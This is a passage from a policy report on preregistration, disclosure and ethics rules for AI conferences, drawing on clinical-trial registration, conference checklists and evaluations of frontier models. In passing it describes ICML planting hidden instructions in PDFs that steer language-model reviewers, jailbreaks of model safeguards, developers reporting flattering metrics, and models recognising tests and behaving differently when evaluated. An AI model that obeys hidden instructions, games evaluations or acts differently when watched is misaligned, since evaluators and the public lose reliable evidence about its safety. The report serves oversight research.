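The FDA has used these powers sparingly. It issued its first public notice of noncompliance in 2021, 14 years after the law passed. The law firm Hogan Lovells' *FDA signals heightened enforcement focus on ClinicalTrials.gov compliance* calls the agency's enforcement sporadic. Between 2013 and April 2026, the agency sent 232 preliminary notices and eight formal ones, according to FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t*.

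Many sponsors have ignored the duty to post results. An internal FDA review found no posted results for 29.6% of the studies it considered highly likely to be subject to this duty (BioSpace, *FDA asks 2,200 drug developers to make trial results public*). On 30 March 2026, the agency sent reminders to more than 2,200 sponsors and researchers about over 3,000 trials (Foley & Lardner, *Clinical Trial Transparency Enforcement*, 2026). It asked them to comply voluntarily. That October, it sent noncompliance letters to two companies, Duchesnay and Addex (Russo, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*, 2026).

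This record weakens the argument that governments will succeed where journals fail. For years, sponsors that broke the law ran little risk of a fine, whereas editors at least have to decide whether to publish each paper they receive.

The law and the journals' rule also set slightly different deadlines. A sponsor that registers 15 days after enrolling its first patient meets the legal deadline but misses the ICMJE's. If AI venues and governments both required developers to file test plans, they could avoid this confusion by agreeing on one deadline.

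### Why the rule partly worked

The journals could use an existing registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, which had been running for five years and accepted trials from any country, including trials that US law didn't cover. Its staff rejected records with missing compulsory fields and checked that entries were consistent, which saved editors some work. As demand grew, the ICMJE also began to accept registries in the WHO's network, and researchers can now choose from 22. AI researchers could register test plans on a general-purpose service such as the Open Science Framework, where the diabetic neuropathy team posted its full protocol. A venue would still have to decide what a complete plan contains, as the ICMJE did with its 20 items.

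The 11 journals made their threat credible by acting together. If *The Lancet* had moved alone, researchers with a trial registered late could have gone to *JAMA* and lost very little. The journals set the same dates and published the same text, so researchers aiming for a top journal could not expect to find a more lenient editor. The agreement never covered the thousands of journals below them, which published most of the papers Blanco and colleagues followed. In practice, late registration could keep researchers out of the best journals and delay publication by some months, but it seldom prevented publication altogether. NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR could impose a similar penalty if they adopted one rule, and three organisers should find it easier to agree than 11 journals did.

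Outsiders can also check compliance with the rule without medical expertise. Experts may argue for weeks over whether a trial's design is sound, but anyone with the right records can see whether the trial was registered before it enrolled its first patient. Compliance was weakest where editors had to use more judgement, for example on whether an outcome was specific enough or a later change was justified. Few safety preconditions could be checked by comparing two dates, and a safety case certainly couldn't.

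Researchers and sponsors also wanted to publish in the journals, which could refuse them. University researchers need papers for their careers, which probably explains why registrations rose most steeply among universities and similar bodies in 2005. Drug companies had other reasons to register, including the 1997 law and their damaged reputations, but they also registered many trials that the law didn't cover.

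Legal duties to register trials existed before the journals acted and grew afterwards, so it is hard to give either the law or the journals full credit. In the society journals, researchers registered 18% of trials of drugs, devices and biological products late, compared with 44% of trials of other treatments, such as surgery and behavioural therapy. Often only the journals' rule applied to those other trials. The law may not explain the whole gap, though, because drug trials also tend to have richer sponsors.

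## What ethics and disclosure rules have done at AI and security conferences

A rule on ethics or safety can lead authors to fill in a form, change their paper or change the research itself. AI and security conferences have had ethics rules long enough that people have begun to measure their effects. Most of these rules concern privacy, bias, consent or experiments on live computer systems, so they are indirect evidence of how a rule on frontier models would work.

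In 2020, when NeurIPS first required impact statements, it sent 13 submissions to ethics reviewers. It rejected four and accepted seven on condition that the authors make changes. The conditions it set that year and in 2021 presumably changed some papers, but the figures don't show whether anyone did their research differently. *AI Ethics Statements* found that the 2020 statements averaged 169 words and leaned positive.

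### What authors write on the form

The largest body of evidence on checklists comes from the Conference on Empirical Methods in Natural Language Processing (EMNLP), a leading venue for language technology. Authors answer 23 questions about their paper's limitations and risks, data and experiments, any human participants, and use of AI tools. In 2025 EMNLP published the checklists of accepted papers. Jinnath and Zhao collected all 3,214 checklists, which contain 73,922 answers, for *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* (2026). Of these papers, 1,809 were in the main track and the rest were in "Findings", which takes papers with narrower contributions.

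Every author has to say whether the paper discusses potential risks. Jinnath and Zhao report that 53% of authors dismissed the risks of their work, and they regard this as a breach of professional duty. But they count only 223 explanations for a "no" in the main track, equal to about 12% of its papers. Most of the 53% therefore probably answered "not applicable", which may be a fair answer for a paper on a subject like Latin grammar.

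Authors who answer "no" to a question that applies to them are supposed to explain why. Of 2,074 such answers in the main track, 213 had no explanation and 721 had one of ten words or fewer, together 45% of the total. Authors left the explanation blank for 17% of their "no" answers on risks, compared with 3% on AI tools. Jinnath and Zhao admit that word count is a crude way to judge an explanation, since a ten-word explanation can be enough and a longer one can be padded.

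Contradictory answers are better evidence of carelessness. In 281 main-track papers (15.5%), authors said that a topic didn't apply and then answered "yes" to a question under it. Some said they had neither used nor created any data, code or models, but claimed to have documented them. The abstract gives the rate of contradictions as 6% and doesn't explain the difference.

EMNLP accepted all of these papers, so blank or contradictory answers evidently didn't prevent publication. Jinnath and Zhao recommend that the online form reject blank explanations and disable questions that don't apply. Both changes would be easy and would produce tidier forms, but an author could still type "our work has no risks."

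The study measures how people fill in the form and provides little evidence on whether their answers are true. Jinnath and Zhao noticed that some authors who said they had discussed risks pointed to a "Limitations" section that covered only technical weaknesses. A reviewer would have to look up each reference to catch this, and one checklist contained more than 40 references to fewer than five sections of the paper.

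Authors may also think that a "yes" helps them. Magnusson and colleagues, whom Jinnath and Zhao cite, studied 10,405 submissions to language-technology conferences and found that papers with more "yes" answers had higher acceptance rates. Careful researchers may be more likely both to answer "yes" and to have their papers accepted. But some authors gave the same answer to every question, which suggests they were not reading the questions.

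### A compulsory section backed by rejection

USENIX set a stricter rule for its 2025 security conference. It required authors to add an ethics section and a section on sharing data and code, and gave them an extra page for both. Authors learned quickly after the first cycle. The programme chairs reported that administrative rejections of all kinds fell from 245 in that cycle to 105 in the second.

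Hantke and colleagues studied this rule as part of a wider history of ethics at four leading security conferences: USENIX Security, the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, the ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security (CCS) and the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS). They read 99 calls for papers and 37 review forms, and interviewed ten senior and ten junior researchers. The interviews show what these researchers think the rules do, but not how common their views are. People who care about ethics were also probably more willing to take part.

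More than half of the interviewees said writing an ethics section helped them reflect on their research. One had thought harder about ethics for USENIX Security 2025 than for any other conference and now uses that work as a starting point for new papers. Others described copying phrases from earlier papers or having a language model write the section. A senior organiser said "almost anyone I've talked to hates it", mostly because of the strict desk rejections.

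The same rule therefore led some authors to think carefully and others to write filler, and an organiser who checks only for a missing section can't tell which is which. USENIX has since made its requirement more specific. According to *A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (2025), every submission for 2026 needs a separate page analysing the ethics of the work from the point of view of the people and organisations it affects. Hantke and colleagues list the questions authors must work through: who those stakeholders are, how the research could affect them, what the authors did to limit harm, and why they decided to go ahead. These questions are harder to answer by copying a sentence from another paper.

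Half of the interviewees complained, though, that conferences rewrite their ethics guidelines every year, so authors who move a paper to another conference must rewrite its ethics section.

### Changes to the paper

Hantke and colleagues also searched the four conferences' papers from 2000 to 2024 for words related to research ethics. These words hardly appeared before 2010, but by 2024 they were in 22.3% of accepted papers, a year before USENIX made the section compulsory. Authors therefore wrote more about ethics while conferences still relied on weaker measures, such as a sentence in the call for papers or a committee that looked at papers reviewers had flagged.

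USENIX Security was the first of the four conferences to mention ethics in its call for papers, in 2013, and had the highest share of papers that discussed ethics in 2024, at 28.3%. CCS first mentioned ethics in its call in 2017, has no central ethics committee and had the lowest share, at 16.5%. This fits the idea that conference rules encourage authors to write about ethics, but four conferences are too few to prove it. The growth of research on human users, where ethics sections were already normal, could explain some of the rise.

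Nishi and colleagues came closer to separating changes in the paper from changes in the research. They could follow flagged papers because ICLR publishes all submissions and their reviews, even for rejected papers. They found ethics flags on 2,498 of 47,893 submissions. The number of flagged papers rose from 107 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2026, about 6% of that year's submissions. Of the flagged papers, 1,857 were rejected or withdrawn, and the 446 resubmissions in the study came from this group.

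| What authors changed after the flag | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing related to the concern | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly the wording, such as claims, limitations or discussion of harms | 153 | 34% |
| Methods, procedures or both | 76 | 17% |

About half of the authors made some relevant change, and twice as many rewrote the text as changed the research itself. Among the 76 papers in the last row, some authors added checks for leaked data, obtained approval from an ethics board or restricted access to their data. The authors mainly changed their methods in five of these papers, mainly changed procedures such as consent and data release in 14, and changed both in 57.

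Rewording can still be useful. If authors stop claiming that a system is ready for hospitals, fewer hospitals may try it. A paper on a frontier model is better if it says that nobody tested the model as an agent with tools, though saying so doesn't make the model safer.

### Changes to the research

The 17% figure is an estimate for papers resubmitted in recognisable form, which may be the ones that changed least. Nishi and colleagues looked for later versions by comparing titles, authors and abstracts, so a thoroughly redesigned project would be harder to find than one with a new introduction. They located only 24% of the rejected and withdrawn papers. They acknowledge missing abandoned projects, but some of the 1,411 papers they did not find may not have appeared yet, since many of the flags came from 2026.

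The study also covers only what happened to flagged papers after ICLR rejected them or their authors withdrew them. It leaves out 641 other flagged papers, over which organisers have more power because they can require changes before the final version. A venue that made acceptance conditional on an extra safety test might do better than 17%, at least if the authors could run the test in time.

Nishi and colleagues read the full review histories of 25 papers to understand why so few authors changed their research. Authors often made partial concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then left those concessions out of the next version. In most cases, only one of the three to five reviewers had raised the ethical concern. In one case, that reviewer gave the paper a 6, while the others gave it a 4 or 5. An author who saw those scores could reasonably conclude that the paper was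 not rejected for ethical reasons.

Only three of the 25 researchers they invited agreed to an interview. One had rewritten the introduction and abstract, left the methods essentially unchanged, and compared review to a "coin flip". Another had cut the disputed part of the project and recruited 5,000 people for another round of data labelling. This researcher still described the main criticism as a matter of presentation, which suggests that researchers may not credit a flag even when their project changes after it.

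Nishi and colleagues recommend that authors resubmitting a paper confidentially tell the new conference about any earlier ethics flag and whether they changed the research or disputed the concern. An independent ethics reviewer would then reassess the problem without seeing the old scores. This would address a gap that also exists in security research, where one of Hantke and colleagues' interviewees had seen a leading conference accept a paper that another had rejected on ethical grounds. Organisers could check authors' answers against ICLR's public reviews, but NeurIPS and ICML publish rejected papers only if the authors agree.

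Advice before the research begins might prevent more harm, but authors may not ask for it. Senior security researchers remembered a service that answered ethics questions in advance. Organisers closed it because few people used it and because authors with serious problems often hadn't noticed them. Conference ethics committees can also miss problems, because they usually examine a paper only if a reviewer flags it, and a reviewer absorbed in the technical details may not. One interviewee suggested that committees also check a random sample of unflagged papers.

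Security researchers think practice has changed. One senior interviewee said the field could no longer run some of the questionable studies it could run 15 years ago. Most interviewees also considered the right to reject unethical papers essential, though as a last resort. These are informed opinions, but Hantke and colleagues did not test whether researchers now design their studies differently, and no one has counted the studies that never took place.

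### Firmer rules on AI use

Conferences have punished misuse of AI in writing and reviewing far more often than ethical problems. At ICLR 2026, organisers looked for references to papers that don't exist, a common mistake in text from language models. At least three people reviewed each paper with suspicious references, and ICLR (2026) reports that it desk-rejected every paper with a confirmed fake reference, though authors could appeal. Security conferences are similarly strict about sharing data and code. Under USENIX Security's *Ethics and open science policy*, authors who don't share them lose their place even after the conference has accepted their paper.

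It takes little expertise to tell that a reference is invented or a dataset is missing. A misleading safety disclosure would be harder to catch, and ICML's experience with its reviewers gives some idea of how many violations organisers might miss.

ICML 2026 placed each reviewer of its main-track papers under one of two policies. One banned any use of language models in reviewing. The other allowed reviewers to use them to understand a paper or polish their own text, but not to assess the paper. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) explains that the organisers hid instructions in the PDFs they sent to reviewers. A person reading the PDF in the usual way wouldn't see them, but a language model would usually follow them and put two particular phrases in its review. The organisers drew each pair at random from a list of 170,000 phrases, so reviewers were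 extremely unlikely to use both by accident.

They found the phrases in 795 reviews by 506 people who had agreed to the ban. A person checked every case. ICML deleted the reviews and rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, because their nominated reviewers were among the offenders. Every submission has to have a nominated reviewer, so this penalty reached 398 of the 506. The other 108 were not reviewing on behalf of a paper in the same round.

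Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the trap was easy to avoid and that people knew about it for almost the whole review period. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* reports an anonymous survey in which 165 of 732 reviewers under the ban (22.5%) admitted using a language model. The survey excluded reviewers whom ICML had caught. The 506 it caught were about 5% of all reviewers under the ban. If the survey respondents were typical, ICML missed roughly four in five rule-breakers.

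Of 425 reviewers who reported working under the permissive policy, 155 (36.5%) had used a model in at least one way that it prohibited, such as identifying a paper's strengths and weaknesses. Some blamed their workload, and others had been unsure what the policy allowed. A safety rule with several categories of permitted secrecy could cause the same confusion.

Even so, the ban changed what reviewers did. The researchers randomly assigned 1,008 reviewers to the ban and 912 to the permissive policy, using only people who had said they would accept either. They ran 500 reviews from each group through Pangram, a commercial detector of AI text. It classified 48.2% of the reviews written under the ban as human-written, compared with 35.4% of those written under the permissive policy. Pangram makes mistakes, but because it checked both groups' reviews and the reviewers were assigned at random,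 this is stronger evidence of a rule's effect than any of the studies of ethics rules provide.

The ban made almost no difference to acceptance rates or review scores. In a separate part of the experiment, the researchers took papers whose authors had allowed AI-assisted reviewing and randomly assigned 1,686 of them to the ban. ICML accepted 27.0% of these and 26.5% of the 15,191 that stayed under the permissive policy. Average scores were 3.31 and 3.32, respectively, on a six-point scale. The comparison may understate the effect of AI, because some reviewers broke the ban and many papers in the permissive group also had reviewers who were subject to it.

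ICML has shown that a conference can run a randomised trial of a rule during a real review cycle, so organisers could probably test safety questions the same way.

### Disputes over false accusations

NeurIPS also hid instructions in papers in 2026, and at least one reviewer wrongly blamed the authors. Sören Auer, a computer scientist at Leibniz University Hannover, sometimes converts papers into Word documents, which made some of the hidden text visible. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports that Auer initially rejected one paper, assuming its authors had planted the text to win a good review, but withdrew the objection after finding hidden text in a second paper and reading about it online. NeurIPS told reviewers who reported the text not to penalise authors for it, but reviewers who didn't report it wouldn't have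 received that instruction.

Auer also objected to treating reviewers as suspects. Nihar Shah, who led ICML's effort, reported "overwhelming support" from researchers tired of reviews colleagues had pasted from a chatbot. In ICML's calculation, Agarwal and colleagues put the chance of wrongly flagging even one review under the ban at 1 in 10,000, but that figure excludes the risk that a reviewer wrongly suspects the authors.

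The NeurIPS position-paper track relied on weaker evidence when it rejected 178 papers as largely AI-written. It used Pangram, which divides a paper into passages and calculates the share it classifies as AI-written. The result depends heavily on passage length. With the usual passages of 250 to 350 words, 42.7% of submissions scored at least 90%, compared with 12.7% when passages were about 100 words. The organisers chose the shorter passages to reduce false accusations.

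A score of at least 90% was enough by itself to reject 77 papers. Another 79 scored at least 80% and had an author with another desk rejection or several single-author submissions. The remaining 22 scored at least 50%, and their authors had denied using AI or hadn't declared it. These authors normally couldn't appeal. The 123 who could had scores between 80% and 90% and no other evidence against them.

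The organisers tested the detector on 159 papers from a 2022 conference, held before ChatGPT existed, and it gave none of them a score of 50% or more. It also made no mistakes on ten samples of human writing that a model had lightly edited, but with so few samples, the true error rate could be as high as a quarter. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* cites a larger test, in which Saha and colleagues ran five detectors on 50,156 reviews. The detectors often classified human reviews as AI-written if a model had polished them. At a large conference, even a low error rate could lead to hundreds of false accusations.

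ICLR was more cautious. It used detectors to decide which papers to examine, but promised to act only if an area chair or senior area chair found concrete evidence, such as a false claim or an invented reference. A venue that suspected a company of hiding a dangerous test result would need at least that standard of proof, because accusing named people of misleading the public about safety is much more serious than accusing them of letting a chatbot write their paper.

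## Whether reviewers could check preregistered evaluations and safety cases

Reviewers could compare a company's paper with its test plan, as medical editors compare a trial report with its registry entry, but only if the plan is detailed and the company filed it before testing. To review a safety case, they would have to judge an argument, often without access to the model.

### What an entry would record

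*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) provides a template for behavioural experiments that would also suit most dangerous-capability evaluations. Researchers give the exact model version and settings, include their prompts verbatim, and set limits on output length and retries. They also decide in advance how to score answers and handle refusals. If another AI model will do the scoring, they record its version and instructions too.

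An entry for a hacking test might look like this:

| Item | Example entry | What authors could otherwise do |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Final version, with refusals loosened | Test several versions and report the least capable |
| Tasks | 40 named hacking tasks | Drop tasks that the model solved |
| Prompts and tools | Prompts attached; command line and web access | Leave out a tool that helps the model |
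| Attempts | Ten per task; one success counts as solving it | Report only first attempts |
| Threshold | Solving eight tasks triggers stronger safeguards | Raise the threshold after seeing the score |
| Analysis | Repeat any attempt that a technical fault interrupts | Count interrupted attempts as failures |

Technical faults do interrupt real tests. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, completed 11 tests in a UK government institute's hardest simulated network before an infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth. Testers might record that result as 11 out of 12 or as 11 out of 11, or they might run the last test again.

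Organisers could base their form on existing guidance. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) covers how to design a protocol, draw out a model's full ability (elicitation), and run and debug the test. The US standards agency NIST has drafted similar advice for automated benchmarks. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) starts earlier, with a question about whether a test's developers publicly registered its design, including how they would choose the tasks, before building it.

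Many published results are too vague to compare with such an entry. On EvalEval's *Evaluation Cards* site, 78% of the benchmark results collected omit at least one detail of the set-up, most often the limit on output length or the settings that control how the model chooses its words.

### Which date could replace enrolment

When a drug trial starts, someone outside the research team signs and dates a consent form. In AI, the nearest equivalent to the start of a trial is the first test of a model, because the company then begins to learn how dangerous the model is. But a company can run a test on its own computers in minutes, and the only record may be in its own logs.

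The start of training is harder to hide. A large training run uses many chips for weeks or months, and the EU already requires notice when a model reaches its compute threshold. A company that files its plan before training begins cannot have adjusted it to suit the model's results. But the chosen tests may have become too easy by the time the model is ready. Companies also make new models by training old ones further, so authors and organisers could disagree about when training started.

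Hundreds of employees may see when a company first uses a model internally, and any of them could later contradict a false date. But METR wants companies to finish testing for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use. A company that did this and filed its plan on the day of first use would be describing tests it had already run.

The best compromise is probably to require an outline before training and a full entry before the first scored test of a named version. In the outline, the company would commit to testing for particular dangers and explain how it would set thresholds. It would fix the tasks and analysis in the full entry, once it knew more about the model.

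Someone outside the company would have to confirm when testing began. An auditor or government institute with access to the logs could do this in a short statement to the organisers. Alternatively, an outside tester could write the tasks and hand them over only after the company had filed its preregistration. The company could not have run those tasks earlier, although it could have practised on similar ones.

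A government could also run the registry. *AI Model Registries* (2024) proposes requiring developers who register a model to share the results of any evaluations they conduct, but does not recommend requiring particular tests. An official registry that also accepted test plans would give venues a timestamped record they didn't have to maintain.

### Early trials of preregistration

*Reproducibility* reports that AI venues did not require preregistration as of October 2025 and argues that they should. It also cites research in which scientists recommended preregistration overall but found that it could make projects longer and more stressful.

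*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) reports a trial whose timing outsiders can check by comparing the protocol's filing date with the models' release dates. (P-hacking means trying different analyses until one gives the desired result.) The researchers tested 14 existing models in 11 configurations and filed their protocol on 25 March 2026. They committed to running it on models that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had not yet released, and specified which would qualify. The first was Grok 4.20, which they used for the main test. They then tried five later models.

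University groups could use this method for hacking or virology tests, since they rarely have access to a model before its release. It is much less useful for checking developers, who may have had the model for months. The results also come too late to affect the release decision.

Preregistered plans can change a great deal during a project. *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (2026) describes a preregistered audit of model rankings in which the researchers logged 147 amendments and halted four defective launches. They kept every negative result and attached a verification record to each amendment. Even with such careful records, a reviewer with a few hours for the whole paper could not examine 147 changes. At the relevant points in the paper, the researchers disclosed amendments that affected their hypotheses, and a venue could require the same for any change to a danger threshold.

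### How much a fixed plan helps

Suppose a model is dangerous and its developer can analyse the test results in five defensible ways. Each analysis has a 20% chance, independent of the others, of wrongly placing the model below the danger threshold. A developer that chooses one analysis in advance has a 20% chance of clearing the model by mistake.

For example, a developer might have five ways to analyse its safety results, each with an independent 20% chance of wrongly clearing an unsafe model. If it tries all five and reports the most favourable, it will clear the model whenever at least one analysis is wrong. The chance that all five are right is 0.8^5, or about 33%, so the chance of wrongly clearing the model is about 67%, even though every number in the paper could be accurate.

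The developer could also register a rule for combining the analyses. If the rule required at least three of the five to put the model below the threshold, the chance of clearing an unsafe model would fall to about 6%. Requiring all five would reduce it to 0.03%, but would also produce more false alarms about safe models. Real analyses share a model and much of the same data, so their errors tend to coincide. That would make picking the best one less misleading than the 67% figure suggests, and would make combining them less useful.

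Small choices in design and analysis can reverse an experiment's result. Vaccaro simulated 2,430 versions of an experiment on anchoring, the tendency to let a number mentioned earlier influence an estimate. The versions differed in choices such as the model, the question and the treatment of extreme answers. Some showed strong anchoring, some none and some the reverse.

Developers sometimes revise their figures after publishing them. An early archived version of OpenAI's post announcing GPT-6 Astra listed the model's hallucination rate, or how often it makes things up, as 4.2%. Three hours later the figure was 2%, according to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026), and the rate for the older GPT-5.6 Sol had fallen from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimate of the available models' performance.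 That may be right, but a dated evaluation plan would help outsiders tell whether a company had corrected an error or switched to a more flattering measure.

### Secret pilots and weak tests

Preregistration does little good if the company already knows the results. It could run all five analyses privately, register one that clears the model, and run that one again for the paper. If the second run gave the same result, the chance of clearing a dangerous model would return to about 67%, even though the published analysis had been registered.

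In Vaccaro's template, researchers therefore list their pilot tests, including how many prompts they tried, which models they used and whether early results influenced the final plan. Honest teams would find this useful. A team that wanted to mislead reviewers would have to lie in writing, and a former employee could expose the lie, but reviewers could not detect it from the paper.

Preregistering a poor test doesn't make it more informative. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, describe a virology test on which OpenAI reported the same score, 59%, for its o3 model and the older o1. OpenAI had used questions with a single correct choice. SecureBio, which developed the test, later had both models identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. OpenAI could have preregistered the easier format in good faith,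 because SecureBio had not yet published its recommended method, and the result would still have hidden o3's improvement.

Reviewers could catch some weak tests if they saw the plan before the results. Journals that offer "registered reports" review the plan first and can provisionally accept the paper before anyone collects the data. An AI journal with a rolling schedule could try this. But a company would then have to delay testing until the reviewers replied, and the journal should not encourage the company to use an untested model in the meantime.

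### A standard for reporting

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, offer a ready-made checklist for papers on dangerous-capability evaluations. They consulted 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. The first version has 28 criteria and covers benchmark tests related to chemical and biological weapons. Developers should report, for example, how many questions they used, which model version they tested, which safeguards were on and how human experts performed. A report gets one point for each criterion it fully satisfies and half a point for each partly satisfied.

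STREAM makes developers say whether they preregistered their evaluations, but doesn't require them to preregister. For full credit, they must state which scores would suggest a dangerous ability is present or absent, and whether they chose those scores before running the test. They should also give the conditions that would prove their overall conclusion wrong. In one sample answer, a developer has registered with another organisation that a score below 60% would be strong evidence against expert-level skill in laboratory troubleshooting. It chose 60% because that was the average score for science undergraduates.

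Reed and colleagues applied the STREAM standard to the spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were written before the standard existed. None gave an example question, full details of elicitation, or specific conditions that would have disproved its conclusion. Google's report also left out human scores. When Reed and colleagues added them, they found that Gemini had outperformed experts on three of six tests and was plausibly level with them on the others. In one of those comparisons, the humans had taken a harder version of the test. Companies may have improved their reports since then.

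Even a detailed checklist takes time and judgement to apply. For most of the tests, two analysts scored the report separately, then all three authors met to settle disagreements, occasionally by vote. They also gave the companies a chance to object. A conference reviewer working alone would probably be less consistent.

McCaslin and colleagues warn that a report can meet the STREAM standard even if its evaluations are highly flawed, and that nobody should use STREAM directly to decide whether a model is safe. A venue could use it to send back incomplete papers, but would still need experts to judge whether the evaluations were sound.

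### What a reviewer could check in a safety case

Take a company that wants to sell a coding assistant to vetted firms. It claims that version 3, sold with its filters on, is very unlikely to give anyone serious help with a cyberattack. A small safety case for that claim might rest on three arguments:

| Argument | Evidence | Reviewers can check on paper | Reviewers need access to check |
|---|---|---|---|
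| The model is poor at hacking | It solved 2 of 40 tasks | Whether the tasks resemble real attacks | Whether better prompts or tools raise the score |
| Filters block misuse | Testers failed to bypass them in 50 hours | Whether they tested the filters customers will get | Whether another team can bypass them |
| Account checks keep criminals out | Staff rejected 30 of 32 fake applicants | Whether the applicants were realistic | Whether staff treat real customers the same way |

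Reviewers could find serious faults from the text alone. With only 40 tasks, the model's true success rate on tasks like these could be as high as about 17%. Two of the three defences, the filters and the account checks, would also fail together if someone stole the model's weights, because the thief could run it without them. The company would then be relying entirely on the model being poor at hacking. Reviewers could ask the company to add evidence about security or to exclude theft from the claim, though excluding theft would make the conclusion much narrower.

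Outsiders already examine company documents in this way. The blog post *GPT-6 Astra* reviews OpenAI's system card for that model and argues that several of the card's claims are unjustified, including claims about the model's inability to hide messages in ordinary-looking text.

Some faults appear only when someone tests the system. The UK AI Security Institute took six hours to find a jailbreak (a way round a model's safeguards) that worked generally on GPT-5.5. OpenAI said that it had fixed the problem and that its final version blocked every serious cyber jailbreak it had verified. But the institute could not properly test that version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). A reviewer with only the paper would be even less able to check OpenAI's claim.

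Testers with good access can still be misled, because models can sometimes recognise a test and may behave differently in real use. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested four frontier models, including a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, and found no confirmed instance of any of them sabotaging safety research. That result is reassuring only to the extent that the models would behave the same way outside the test.

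Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI revised it to clarify which alignment tests it had built after training. The revision also warned that a lack of observed failures does not show that the model is reliable across settings, and that readers should consider the findings on whether the model recognised tests. Reviewers can require authors to look for and report signs of such recognition, but they cannot tell from a paper whether a particular model changed its behaviour because it was being tested.

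### The risk of one-sided argument

One criticism of safety cases is that the people who write them already want to conclude that their product is safe, so they may look harder for supporting evidence than for problems. McCaslin and colleagues point to other industries that have defended their products with flawed or selective evidence. Tobacco companies promoted smoking as safe for decades, and Volkswagen manipulated emissions tests on its diesel cars.

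Scientists also argue for their own conclusions in papers, and reviewers are used to that. A reviewer who knows the field can often think of published evidence against a scientific claim, but the most important evidence against a claim about a commercial model may be in the company's own files.

A venue could require each safety case to include a section on evidence against its claim, preferably written by people who did not write the rest. STREAM already has developers describe notable disagreements over how to interpret their results. Preregistration would also help, because a company that had committed to a threshold would have to explain any change to it.

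### DeepSeek-R1 at *Nature*

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released its R1 model in January 2025 with weights that anyone could download and run. It submitted a paper on R1 to *Nature* on 14 February, as *DeepSeek sets example for AI firms to have work peer reviewed* (2025) reports. Eight referees reviewed the paper over several rounds, and *Nature* published it with the review file on 17 September. R1 is thought to be the first major language model to go through peer review, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*.

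The referees noted that safety information was missing, and DeepSeek added a section on safety. The company also clarified what kinds of data it had trained R1 on and toned down language that made the model sound human.

In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that jailbreaks can get R1 to produce plans for making explosives, that its reasoning ability can make such plans more practical, and that further training can weaken its safeguards. After running public and in-house safety tests, including multilingual and jailbreak tests, they rate R1's inherent safety as "moderate", comparable to the May 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and as "superior" when R1 runs with a separate risk control system. People who download the weights can leave that system out, and if they do, the lower rating applies.

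Readers learned useful information from this, including a rating that DeepSeek had little commercial reason to advertise. Lewis Tunstall, a Hugging Face engineer and one of the referees, told Scientific American that it is very hard to evaluate whether such systems pose risks without a norm of sharing much of this process publicly.

But the published section came about eight months after the release. By then, people had downloaded R1 more than 10.9 million times from Hugging Face alone. If the referees had found something alarming, DeepSeek could not have recalled those copies.

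The review also left gaps. *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, on Springer Nature Communities, is by an AI governance researcher who read the paper's 83 pages of supplementary material and wrote a longer critique for another journal. The critic called the safety evaluation "very thorough" but objected that it used only static tests, whereas real attackers look for new methods. The critic also wanted to know where the training data came from and who would be responsible if the model caused harm. In the main paper's safety statement, DeepSeek mentions no test of whether R1 could give serious help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack, which is the first thing many safety preconditions would cover.

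*Nature*'s referees had unusually good conditions. There were eight of them, they had months to work, and they could download the model and test it themselves. With a closed model, they would have had to rely on the company for access.

### Finding capable reviewers

A conference with more than 30,000 submissions could not give many papers eight referees. It would also struggle to find reviewers who understand both the danger and how models are tested for it. A virologist may not realise that a different prompt could change a model's score, and a machine-learning researcher may not know which laboratory questions are hard. Staff or ordinary reviewers could check dates and version numbers and leave harder questions to specialists, perhaps on a confidential panel like the one Vishwarupe and colleagues propose.

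Specialists may still disagree. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had experienced AI safety researchers score proposals for new research. Before any discussion, the researchers' preferences between proposals agreed about 53% of the time, little better than the 50% expected by chance. After they talked in pairs, agreement rose to 68% for preferences they held with strong confidence. Some of the early disagreements arose because someone had misread a proposal. Choosing between research ideas is different from checking a safety case, but organisers would probably be wise to have specialists discuss a case before they vote on it.

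Baig and colleagues also tested whether AI models could make these choices. They used 92 pairs of proposals with larger differences in score, and estimated human agreement on these pairs at 77%. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' choices 60% of the time, with a margin of error of about ten percentage points. It agreed 69% of the time on 74 pairs in which the two proposals addressed different questions. If those pairs were all part of the 92, it agreed on only about 4 of the other 18. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that models give too much weight to how well a proposal answers the question it was written for.

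Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, though both were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents. With so few pairs, small differences between models mean little. A commenter on the online forum LessWrong also doubted that either the people or the models in *TASTE* had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

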